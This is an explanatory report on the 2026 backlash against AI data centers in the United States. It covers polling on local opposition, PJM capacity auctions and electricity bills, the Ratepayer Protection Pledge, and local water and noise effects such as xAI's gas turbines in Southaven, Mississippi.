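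The center cited the need to protect infrastructure. Its analysts wrote that "domestic violent extremists", from white supremacists to anarchists, were "likely interested in targeting" data centers in the Philadelphia area through physical attacks or hacking. They based this on news reports and social media posts, including one by a user who wanted to "burn down" data centers. Other examples were much weaker, such as a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*.

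The analysts acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target AI data centers" in the area, but warned that three data centers planned there could attract protests. They listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, said he was troubled that the center had associated AI skeptics with terrorists.

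The shooting and the firebombing made the general warning look more reasonable than it had in December, but protest is still a poor predictor of violence. Protests against data centers are common and only a handful of violent incidents are known, so police who look for attackers among disruptive protesters will mostly find people who aren't planning violence. A direct threat against a named official is rarer and gives investigators far more useful information.

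Pennsylvania has made this mistake before. In 2010, Governor Ed Rendell apologized after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking, a method of extracting natural gas. The 2025 bulletin drew complaints from left and right. The Inquirer column *You hate data centers* (2026) accused a "corrupt Establishment" of treating concerned citizens as terrorists or foreign agents, and Horowitz made much the same complaint from the right.

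Horowitz also points to a larger set of documents that Wired obtained, more than 1,000 pages from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers. They describe "anti-technology extremism" as an emerging domestic threat. Horowitz says the evidence is mostly a few unverified threats against politicians. He also objects to the Trump administration's decision to send federal marshals with surveyors working on power lines for data centers in Carroll County, Maryland. He sees this as a way to make conservative landowners look dangerous.

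## What the polls show

In polls from May to August 2026, between 34% and 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near them. Tom's Hardware reported in an August headline that "over 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers." That figure was probably based on Gallup's March survey, which asked people only about their own area.

### Gallup's survey

Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,000 adults by phone from March 2 to 18. It asked whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. It found that 71% were opposed (48% strongly and 23% somewhat) and 27% were in favor (7% strongly).

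The margin of error was 4 points, so the true share of opponents was probably between 67% and 75%. "Over 70%" might therefore be slightly too high, but a large majority was almost certainly opposed. The margin accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for the effect of the question's wording.

Opposition was 75% among Democrats, 74% among independents and 63% among Republicans. The gap between the parties was wider for strong opposition, at 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. Women were more opposed than men, by 76% to 68%. Gallup found opposition of 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. Each regional figure is based on a few hundred interviews, so the gap between East and West could easily be chance. Urban and rural residents hardly differed, even though many of the best-known disputes are in rural areas.

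In the same survey, Gallup asked a similar question about a local nuclear power plant, and 53% were opposed. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. Most of the difference comes from men, who were 30 points more likely to oppose a data center than a nuclear plant, compared with 9 points among women. The nuclear question mentioned electricity for the country, which nearly everyone wants, while the data center question mentioned AI, which many people don't want, so the comparison doesn't show that people think data centers are more dangerous.

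In April, Gallup asked members of its online panel to explain their views on data centers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Pollution, including noise, came up in 16% of answers. About one in five opponents mentioned effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic costs. Most of the rest worried about AI. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

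When asked an open question, only 15% of opponents mentioned higher utility bills, according to Pluribus News. People seem far more worried about bills when a pollster raises the subject. In a December 2025 survey described in Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), 88% of voters were at least somewhat concerned about how data centers' electricity use would affect energy prices. Open questions show which concerns come to mind first, while direct questions also pick up concerns that people rarely think about.

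### Near home or anywhere

In April 2026, Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters and found that 53% opposed building data centers across the United States, 65% opposed building them in their local area, and 73% to 74% opposed building them on property near their home. If Gallup's respondents made the same distinction, a little under 60% would have opposed data centers in general. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) also suggests that fewer people oppose data centers in general, since only 51% of respondents in that late August poll said new ones were bad for the country.

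Most people who would oppose a data center near home apparently don't want more of them elsewhere either. Gallup described the public's attitude as "not in my backyard", and some people do accept data centers as long as they go elsewhere. In the Change Research survey, support fell from about 36% in the national question to 17% or 18% in the question about property near home.

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg surveys, rejects the phrase. He argues that people near proposed sites and people far from them are equally opposed, according to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026). This is good evidence that a nearby proposal isn't what turns people against data centers. It doesn't show whether opponents would accept the same building in another state.

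In a survey by Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises AI labs, only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* presented this as a sign that opposition to data centers reflects a broader anger about AI. But Fortune also gives 8% as the share of all Americans who know for sure that they live near one. If both figures are right, opponents are no less likely than anyone else to have a data center nearby.

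### How pollsters ask

Gallup's interviewers read out four choices, two for and two against, and only 3% of people gave no opinion. Many more choose a neutral answer when a pollster offers one. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 61% opposed new data centers in their area, 14% supported them and 25% did neither. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) used nearly the same wording as Gallup but let people choose "no opinion". It found 65% opposed and fewer than one in five in favor.

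Other polls found opposition below half. In Politico's July poll, 41% opposed a data center within three miles of home, BTW Media reported. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reported 46% opposition in a survey about ten kinds of local development. Data centers had the least support, at 26%, compared with 58% for new housing. The polling firm Public First conducted both surveys.

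Milltown's survey in May is the outlier, with 38% of respondents in favor of a data center near their home and 34% against. A neutral option can't explain this result, because it should have lowered support as well as opposition, yet support was 11 points higher than in Gallup's poll. Milltown's work for AI labs is a reason for caution, but the same survey also produced a result that AI labs would be unlikely to want, with 49% supporting a moratorium on new data centers and only 16% opposing one.

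The highest figures for local opposition come from polls of registered voters by Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate and energy news site Heatmap. In August, 75% were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). A Decision Desk poll run by SurveyMonkey found 69% opposed, TechRadar (2026) reported. In the newest national poll, from November 15 to 17, 57% were opposed, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

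| Poll | Date in 2026 | Where the data center would be | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | In your area | 71% | 27% |
| Change Research | April | Local area | 65% | 25–26% |
| Milltown Partners, in Axios | May | Near your home | 34% | 38% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | In your area | 61% | 14% |
| Politico, in BTW Media | July | Within three miles | 41% | 24% |
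| ITIF | August | In your community | 46% | 26% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November | In your community | 57% | 35% |

The polls also surveyed different groups. Gallup and Annenberg surveyed adults, Change Research and Milltown surveyed registered voters, and Rasmussen surveyed people it considered likely to vote. Because of all these differences, each pollster's results are best compared with its own earlier results.

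In Milltown's survey, 49% wanted a moratorium but only 34% would oppose a data center near home, so at least 15% of respondents wanted a moratorium without opposing a local project. They may want time for better rules. Meyer (2026) reported in *The Backlash to the Boom* that a majority in Heatmap's May poll supported some form of nationwide moratorium, and that 40% strongly supported a temporary pause. These results fall well short of showing majority support for a permanent ban on new data centers.

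### The change since 2025

Gallup first asked about data centers in March 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare with its 71%. Heatmap has asked the same question four times. In August 2025, about 43% of its respondents said they would support a data center near them and 42% said they would oppose one. A year later, opposition was 33 points higher. Politico's results come from its *Poll* (2026) and its July survey.

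| Poll | Share opposed to a data center nearby |
|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 42% (August 2025), 51% (February 2026), 70% (May), 75% (August) |
| Change Research, local area | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December), 65% (April 2026) |
| Politico | 28% (January 2026), 41% (July), 50% (October) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (February–March 2026), 61% (June–July) |
| Rasmussen Reports | 52% (July 2026), 57% (November) |

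Opposition to data centers rose in all five series, though the pollsters found different levels of it. The two steepest increases, in the Heatmap and Change Research polls, aren't fully independent, because Change Research owns Embold Research, the firm that conducts Heatmap's polls. Rasmussen's increase is small enough to be partly chance. But Politico, which found some of the lowest levels of opposition, also recorded a 22-point rise in about nine months.

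The shift occurred in both parties. In Heatmap's August poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats, 65 among independents and 43 among Republicans. In Politico's polls, support among Trump's 2024 voters fell from 45% in January to 34% in July, while opposition among Kamala Harris's voters rose from 33% to 53% over the same period.

People also became more negative about particular effects. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compared Pew Research Center surveys from January and from July and August, the second with 10,548 adults. The share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49%, while the share who thought so for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and for home energy costs from 38% to 50%. Far fewer thought data centers were mostly bad for local jobs (24%) or tax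 revenue (21%), though both shares had grown by 9 points. Heatmap found an even sharper change on electricity, with the share of people who said data centers had helped drive up power prices rising from 28% in August 2025 to 53% by May 2026.

Concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the year by September, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Opposition was higher in Politico's October poll and Rasmussen's November poll than in their July polls, so there was no sign that it had peaked.

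### Whether people are really objecting to AI

University of Virginia researchers ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. They concluded that people judge the other three by their own advantages and drawbacks, but use a proposed data center to judge the whole AI industry, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). Stephen Ansolabehere concluded nearly the opposite from a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, published by Harvard's Salata Institute, in which he found that people judge data centers "the way they judge other big industrial projects nearby". His survey preceded most of the rise in opposition, so both conclusions could have been right at the time.

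In the Annenberg surveys, fear of AI does not easily explain the recent rise in opposition to local data centers. Opposition grew by 12 points from spring to summer, while the share of respondents expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same (42%, then 39%). People who use AI often are much more hopeful about it, yet 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of people who never use it. Change Research asked about local construction with and without the words "artificial intelligence" and got nearly the same answers. This is weaker evidence, because by April 2026 many voters would have thought of AI even without those words.

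Dislike of AI could explain why opposition to data centers is so much higher than opposition to warehouses, even if it doesn't explain the increase since spring. Young people may be an example. In the Annenberg survey, 70% of adults under 30 opposed local data centers, compared with 57% of those 65 and older. In March, Gallup found no meaningful difference by age.

### How firm these opinions are

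Most Americans feel they don't know a lot about data centers, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026) found that in January, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Learning more may turn people against data centers, but opponents may also follow the news about them more closely.

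When the Rainey Center, a policy group, told voters in a poll that modern data centers recycle their water, net support rose by 31 points. The effect would probably be smaller in a real dispute, where voters would also hear from opponents.

Money might persuade some people too. The University of Virginia researchers asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, the amount a developer had offered each household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, but 22% wanted more than $1 million, which is in practice a refusal. The offer was hypothetical, and many people might accept less or reject the deal once they knew where the data center would be built.

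National polls are also weak evidence of opinion in any one town. Gallup surveyed 1,000 people, and the country has more than 3,000 counties, so most counties had nobody in the sample. A council deciding on a rezoning can't assume that 71% of its residents are opposed.

It is even harder to tell how much the issue matters compared with others. In Politico's October poll, 47% said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, and 36% said the same about a Republican. Respondents were considering this issue on its own. In an election, someone strongly against a data center may still vote for a candidate who wants it because they care more about prices, immigration or party. In the same poll, 46% didn't know where their own House candidate stood on data centers.

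## Whether data centers raise household electricity bills

Half of the respondents in Pew's summer survey thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs. They are probably right if they live where the company PJM runs the power grid, which is in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. The evidence for the rest of the country is more mixed, and until 2024 growing demand for electricity tended to go with lower prices.

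### How one large customer changes other people's bills

Much of a household's electricity bill covers fixed costs, such as power lines and substations, that stay the same however much power the utility sells. A new customer who shares those costs can lower the price for everyone else.

Suppose a hypothetical utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents of fixed cost per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of demand. If the utility can serve it with existing equipment, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility has to spend another $300 million a year on lines and substations, it rises to 10.8 cents. If the data center pays the same fixed charge per kilowatt-hour as everyone else, other customers pay less as long as the new equipment costs under $200 million a year. Large users often pay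 a lower charge, which reduces the amount the utility can spend before other customers' bills rise.

A utility usually recovers the cost of a substation built for a data center over decades. If the developer cancels the data center, or it closes after five years, the utility's other customers may have to pay the rest, known as a stranded cost.

A shortage of power plants can raise bills even if data centers pay for all the equipment they need. When demand grows faster than supply, the market price rises for every buyer, including households whose own use hasn't changed. This has happened in PJM.

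### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM holds auctions in which power plants sell capacity, a promise to be available when the grid needs them during a given year. Businesses can also sell capacity by promising to use less electricity at busy times. The electricity itself is sold separately. PJM buys enough capacity to cover the year's highest forecast demand plus a reserve. It normally does this three years ahead, but it held the latest auction less than two years ahead. Companies that supply households pay for their share of the capacity and generally pass the cost on to their customers.

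All sellers in an area receive the same price. If PJM has to accept a more expensive offer to cover new data centers, a plant that has been running for 30 years also gets the higher price.

The prices below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, estimated the amounts attributable to data centers. RTO Insider reported the firm's estimate for 2025/26, and Utility Dive reported those for 2027/28 and 2028/29, along with a four-year total of $29.4 billion. The 2026/27 figure is that total minus the other three years' estimates.

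| Year, starting in June | Price per MW per day | Total | Due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

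PJM's capacity price rose more than ninefold in one year, but from an unusually low level. It was $164.77 in 2018/19, about half the latest price. PJM also changed how it credits power plants in 2025/26, which reduced the capacity on offer, so data centers don't account for the whole increase.

The monitor estimated the effect of data centers by recalculating the auctions without them. This is a reasonable way to measure how much they added to the cost of a particular auction. It is a less reliable guide to what prices would have been if nobody had built data centers, because several years of low prices might have led more old power plants to close, which would have raised prices anyway.

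PJM blamed the shortfall in its 2027/28 auction on a surge in data center demand and global supply chain trouble. High prices should encourage companies to build power plants, but new plants and upgrades provided only 525 MW in the latest auction, about 0.4% of the capacity PJM bought. *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains that developers struggle to get permits, sites and equipment, and that a price PJM guarantees for only one year is a weak reason to build a plant that has to earn money for decades. Nearly all the extra money from higher prices therefore goes to existing plants.

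The latest auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability target. PJM says the shortfall will leave it with smaller reserves and a higher risk of blackouts, but won't necessarily cause them.

A cap kept prices from rising further. Utility Dive reports that it resulted from an agreement between PJM and Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania. PJM estimates that without the cap, the 2028/29 price would have been $554.72 in most of its territory and the total cost would have been $13.3 billion higher. The cap probably also explains why data centers' share of the cost fell after 2025/26, the last year without one, because a lower total leaves less of an increase to attribute to them. But PJM warns that capping prices can discourage the investment that would end the shortage.

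### From the auction price to a monthly bill

In this example, a household uses an assumed 2 kilowatts (kW) when demand across the whole grid peaks, though a large house with air conditioning may use far more. PJM multiplies peak demand by 0.9401 to calculate how much capacity to buy. This multiplier includes a 20% reserve, but it is below 1 because PJM counts only about 78% of the average plant's full capacity, to allow for times when the plant can't run.

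| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Capacity the household needs: 2 kW × 0.9401 | 1.88 kW |
| Price for 2028/29: $325 per MW, divided by 1,000 | 32.5 cents per kW per day |
| Daily cost: 1.88 × 32.5 cents | 61 cents |
| Monthly cost: 61 cents × 30.4 days | about $18.60 |

At the 2024/25 price, the same household would pay about $1.65 a month. That comparison is rough because PJM credited plants differently then.

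The example also assumes that the household's supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price and passes on exactly what it pays. But some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect their customers from the auction price. PJM bought about 4% less capacity than it wanted, so the actual charge could be slightly lower.

If data centers account for 38% of the cost, they add at most about $7 a month to this household's bill through the latest auction. This is an upper limit because the monitor's $6.3 billion includes capacity for the data centers themselves, which they pay for in their own bills. Calculating a more exact figure would require knowing what the auction price would have been without them.

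PJM's estimate for an earlier auction suggests that the example is realistic. When the price increased from $269.92 to $329.17, PJM expected some customers' bills to rise by 1.5% to 5%, according to Energy Central. In the example, the same increase adds $3.40 a month, or 2.3% of a $150 bill.

Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17% to 20% in 2025, and Lahvis and colleagues say capacity prices were part of the reason. That year's jump in the capacity price to $269.92 would add about $14 a month to the example household's bill. That would be a 9% rise on a $150 bill, about half the increase in New Jersey.

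Capacity is only one part of the bill, and the example leaves out energy and transmission. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers have raised those costs too. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% from 2024, Utility Dive reported, though fuel prices and the weather also affect that total.

### Paying for data centers that don't exist yet

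Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the 2027/28 auction, about $6.2 billion was for data centers that had not yet been built. PJM has to buy capacity in advance, so it relies on forecasts, which depend partly on what utilities expect from developers. A developer may ask several utilities about the same project, or lose a zoning vote after a utility has counted the project.

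There were signs in 2026 that the forecasts were too high. At the end of 2025, Exelon, which owns several utilities in PJM, considered 18 GW of projects highly likely, but by July that had fallen to 11 GW. In a letter to PJM, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, cites this drop and asks PJM to adjust its next auction. The auction was due in December, two months before PJM would normally finish a new forecast, so customers could pay for capacity that the new forecast showed they didn't need.

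The letter also mentions the "worsening climate for local approvals of data centers". Local opposition can therefore affect bills far from the site of a dispute. If rejected projects are removed from the forecast in time, PJM can buy less capacity, probably at a lower price. Otherwise, households pay for capacity to serve data centers that opponents have already stopped.

By November, the market monitor and ratepayer advocates from several states wanted PJM to postpone the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). They said going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

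### States where demand grew and prices fell

The best evidence that growth in electricity use can lower prices comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) found that from 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew fastest and generally rose in states where use shrank. The researchers then used regression, a statistical method that can separate the effect of one factor from others. The link between growth and lower prices was among their most stable results, according to the American Public Power Association.

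One would expect this if utilities had spare capacity and new customers shared the fixed costs. It also fits the national trend. *The Role of Load Growth in Electricity Price Trends* (Hledik, 2026) showed that average retail prices had risen about as fast as inflation. Ryan Hledik is at Brattle, a consulting firm that has worked with the laboratory on electricity prices.

But the result covers all growth in electricity use, including new factories and electric heating, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data centers. Low prices could also be a cause of that growth rather than a result, since companies that need a lot of power have good reason to choose states where it is cheap and plentiful. And a state's average price can fall without any household paying less, because data centers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than homes do, so selling more power to them lowers the average.

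The period the study covers matters even more, because its data end before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. PJM's capacity prices were lower in 2024/25 than in any of the previous six years.

Comparisons between states also tend to miss the kind of price rise PJM has had. The latest auction set one price for PJM's whole territory, so a data center in Virginia raises the cost of capacity in New Jersey as much as in Virginia. Virginia's customers can share their local grid costs with the new data center, a benefit New Jersey's customers don't get. A comparison of the two states could therefore make growth in demand appear to lower prices even if it had raised them in both.

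The two findings are therefore compatible. New demand lowered prices, or at least did not raise them, where the grid had spare capacity, and it raised them in PJM once supply ran short. In a December 2025 presentation, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, Wiser says the effect of data centers "could go either way". This also supports Wachtel's argument that location matters, but a town can't avoid the price rise by refusing a data center if the next town in PJM accepts it.

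### Separate tariffs for large users

Many utilities have adopted or proposed separate tariffs (the prices and terms on which they sell power) for data centers and other very large users. These typically require a long contract, a minimum payment even if the customer uses little power, and a deposit or other financial guarantee. The customer may also have to pay for the lines and substations it needs.

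Such terms address stranded costs well. If a data center closes early, its owner still owes the utility money, and the guarantee helps if the owner goes bankrupt. State regulators can enforce a tariff once they have approved it. How well it protects households depends partly on whether the minimum payment covers the full cost of the equipment and whether the contract lasts long enough for the utility to recover that cost.

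However, a state's tariff has little effect on the price in PJM's capacity auction. Even if a data center paid for its own substation and all of its own capacity, its demand would still raise the price everyone else pays for capacity.

### On-site power and a separate auction

Bowring wants data centers to arrange their own power generation. For those that can't, he proposes that PJM hold separate auctions and buy capacity under 15-year contracts. Data centers would then no longer raise the price in the main auction, and the longer contracts would give investors more reason to build plants. If a forecast was too high, other customers wouldn't have to pay for the unused capacity.

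According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, the monitor says that requiring new data centers to bring their own generation would limit or remove the effect of uncertain forecasts, but not the effect of data centers already on the grid. New plants for data centers would also need some of the same scarce equipment as plants for everyone else.

A data center that generates its own power on site still needs PJM to keep capacity ready if it relies on the grid when its generators fail. It adds far less to other people's costs if it agrees to shut down at those times. On-site gas turbines may also cause pollution nearby, and electricity bills don't reflect that harm.

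PJM chose a different remedy, a one-time "backstop" purchase to fill the shortfall in its auctions. Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026) reported in August that the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts. Much of the argument was about who should pay, and the Joint Consumer Advocates, which represents PJM customers, had objected to charging suppliers that serve no data centers for costs that data centers cause.

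The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs. PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). In October, the Trump administration took much the same position as the consumer advocates when the Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

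PJM filed a revised plan on October 29, with bidding to open on March 1, 2027, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026). By then, it was also uncertain how much capacity PJM needed. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reported an analysts' estimate that PJM might buy as little as 630 MW. The original target was 6,800 MW, but utilities had since lowered their forecasts for large users. If PJM had bought the capacity in the fall as planned, customers might have been committed to paying for a lot of capacity they didn't need.

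### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

President Trump introduced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) says the pledge "ensures" that AI data centers can grow without raising electricity costs for families.

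The companies promised to build, obtain or fund enough new generation to cover their data centers' demand, and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The Environmental Protection Agency later described the promise a little differently, saying companies will "build, bring, or buy" all the energy they need and pay its full cost, as quoted in W.Media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers*.

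Whether a data center company builds a new power plant or buys the output of an existing one could matter a lot to households. A new plant adds to the supply, while buying existing output may leave less for everyone else, even if the company pays full price. A company that builds a plant can also reduce the supply for a time, because a data center that opens three years before its plant uses existing capacity until the plant is ready.

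In July, the administration expanded the pledge to 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 Republican governors, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* points out that signing creates no legal obligation and that there appears to be no penalty for breaking the pledge, so a household whose bill goes up can't use it to get its money back.

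Bowring says companies can't keep the pledge in PJM under the current rules, even if they are willing to pay, because their demand raises the auction price for everyone. He thinks they could keep it only if there were a separate auction.

The pledge may still be useful if it leads to enforceable rules. In a statement published in the White House's *What They Are Saying* (2026), Oklahoma Gas & Electric, which signed the pledge, connected its promise to a tariff it had proposed for large users. Congress could also make the promise law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously passed a similar bill sponsored by Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, the Missoula Current reported. The committee vote doesn't change what households pay, but the two parties rarely agree on data centers in Washington.

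### What would settle the question for one state

To find out whether data centers have raised bills in a state, an analyst would need each utility's household prices, separate from business prices, for several years before and after the data centers opened. The analyst would also need to know how much of any price change came from fuel, storm repairs and replacing old equipment.

The next step is to compare what data centers pay with what it costs to serve them. This requires data on each center's actual power use, especially during peak demand, and a list of the lines, substations and plants that the utility would not have built without that center. It also requires the contracts, which set minimum payments and determine who pays if a project fails. Utilities and developers often keep these terms confidential, so a state regulator may be able to make this comparison when an outside researcher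 can't.

A state in PJM would also need the market monitor's recalculated auction prices and the share of each utility's capacity that long-term contracts or its own plants protect from those prices. A data center could pass the test for its own utility and still raise bills in the other 12 states. For auctions already held, the key figure is the number of forecast data centers running by June 2027 and June 2028, because customers will pay for the capacity bought for them whether or not they open.

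## What a host community bears and gains

A new data center can raise capacity prices across PJM's 13 states, but its noise and exhaust mostly affect people within a few miles. The common complaint that a finished data center employs few people is true almost everywhere. Noise, air pollution and strain on the water supply vary greatly between sites, and the figure often quoted for water use describes an extreme case.

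### Water

A data center causes water use at the power plants that supply its electricity, in addition to any water it uses for cooling on site. Many power plants boil water to drive a turbine and lose some of it to evaporation when they cool the steam. Those plants may be in another county or state. Adding the two amounts together makes sense for a national total, but it exaggerates how much water the host town has to supply.

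How much water a data center uses on site depends mainly on how much of its heat it removes by evaporation. Evaporating one liter of water takes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. A data center that ran at 100 MW around the clock and shed all its heat this way would evaporate about 3.6 million liters a day, or 950,000 gallons. A closed-loop, air-cooled one would need almost no new water, though its fans could be noisy. Some designs evaporate water only in hot weather, when a town's own demand is also highest.

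Kubersky cites the common figure that data centers can use up to five million gallons of water a day, as much as a city of 50,000 people. A site would need to run at more than 500 MW and rely entirely on evaporation to use that much. Some planned sites are large enough, but the figure is very misleading for data centers in general. Wachtel cites a total of 66 billion liters for all American data centers in 2023, or about 48 million gallons a day. Ten sites using five million gallons a day each would have accounted for all of it. If there were about 3,000 data centers then, each used about 16,000 gallons a day on average.

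Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and its legislature's nonpartisan auditor, JLARC, similarly called the industry's current water use sustainable. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a brief from George Mason University's CARE that draws heavily on JLARC's work, reports that about 83% of the state's data centers use no more water than an average large office building and that the industry accounts for less than 0.5% of the water withdrawn in Virginia.

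However, a statewide average can hide a local shortage. The other 17% of data centers may include the largest ones. *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* warns that a cluster of large data centers can need as much water as a small town. Environmental groups told Radio IQ (2024) that JLARC had not properly assessed the industry's effects.

The effect of a data center's water use depends on the size of the local supply. The proposed data center in Imperial County, California, would use 260 million gallons a year, enough for about 7,000 people at the 100 gallons per person a day implied by Kubersky's comparison. The county has about 180,000 residents, and its irrigation district has rights to 3.1 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year, nearly 4,000 times what the data center would take. The project would have little effect on the total supply, most of which goes to farms, although any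 new use is controversial on a river that is short of water. In a town of 7,000 people with its own wells and treatment plant, the same data center would double demand. A council should compare a project's maximum daily use with the town's spare capacity on the hottest day of the year.

Recycled water could reduce the strain, if the company builds the equipment. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI promised a recycling plant that would reduce its use of the aquifer beneath the city. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that officials never secured a binding agreement, and that construction paused with the plant partly finished. Finishing it would cost another $100 million, according to the director of a local water group. The company said it could resume work in early 2027.

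### Noise in Southaven, Mississippi

xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026, trains its Grok chatbot at a Memphis data center called Colossus 2. The grid couldn't supply enough power quickly, so in August 2025 the company began installing gas turbines on trailers at an old power plant site in Southaven, just across the state line. Mississippi's environmental regulators had told Mississippi Today that the temporary turbines could generate only about 400 MW. By July 2026 there were 69 of them, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW.

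Jason Haley, who lives nearby, first mistook the noise for a neighbor's leaf blower. At a city meeting in January, he told Southaven's aldermen that he heard it constantly inside his house and that earplugs helped little, the Mississippi Free Press reported. Taylor Logsdon's children told Scientific American that the noise kept them awake. Mayor Darren Musselwhite, who calls xAI's investment a "tremendous game-changer", took his own readings and acknowledged that the noise was often "unacceptable".

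Haley's readings ranged from the 40s to the mid-50s in decibels. In 1974, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommended a limit of 55 decibels, averaged over a day and night with extra weight for noise at night. Constant noise reaches this limit at 48.6 decibels, according to the *Raylan Data Center Noise Summary Report* (2026), a developer's filing in Kentucky. The readings fall on both sides of that level. Constant noise at 55 decibels would average about 61 on the EPA's scale, but the range doesn't show how long the noise stayed at 55.

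Ordinary decibel readings can also understate low-frequency noise. Most American noise rules use A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low frequencies because people hear them less well. Jamie Banks, who runs the advocacy group Quiet Communities, told WPLN News (2026) that this is a poor measure of the effect on a community, since low-frequency sound travels far and passes through walls. An acoustics firm reported in March that low-frequency noise from the Southaven plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the normal background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. By the usual rule that a sound seems twice as loud with each 10-decibel increase, that is a difference of 20 to 40 decibels.

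Data centers that run on grid power can be much quieter. Nelson Acoustical (2025) took measurements near one in Prince William County, Virginia, and estimated that it added 2 to 4 decibels to the low-frequency noise from traffic. The firm also found a constant low tone that would probably be audible inside a house, though it would measure only 14 A-weighted decibels there. A comparison site with traffic but no data center had a broadly similar mix of frequencies. Residents who complain of a hum can therefore be right even when a standard meter shows almost nothing, but it may take an expert to prove where the hum comes from.

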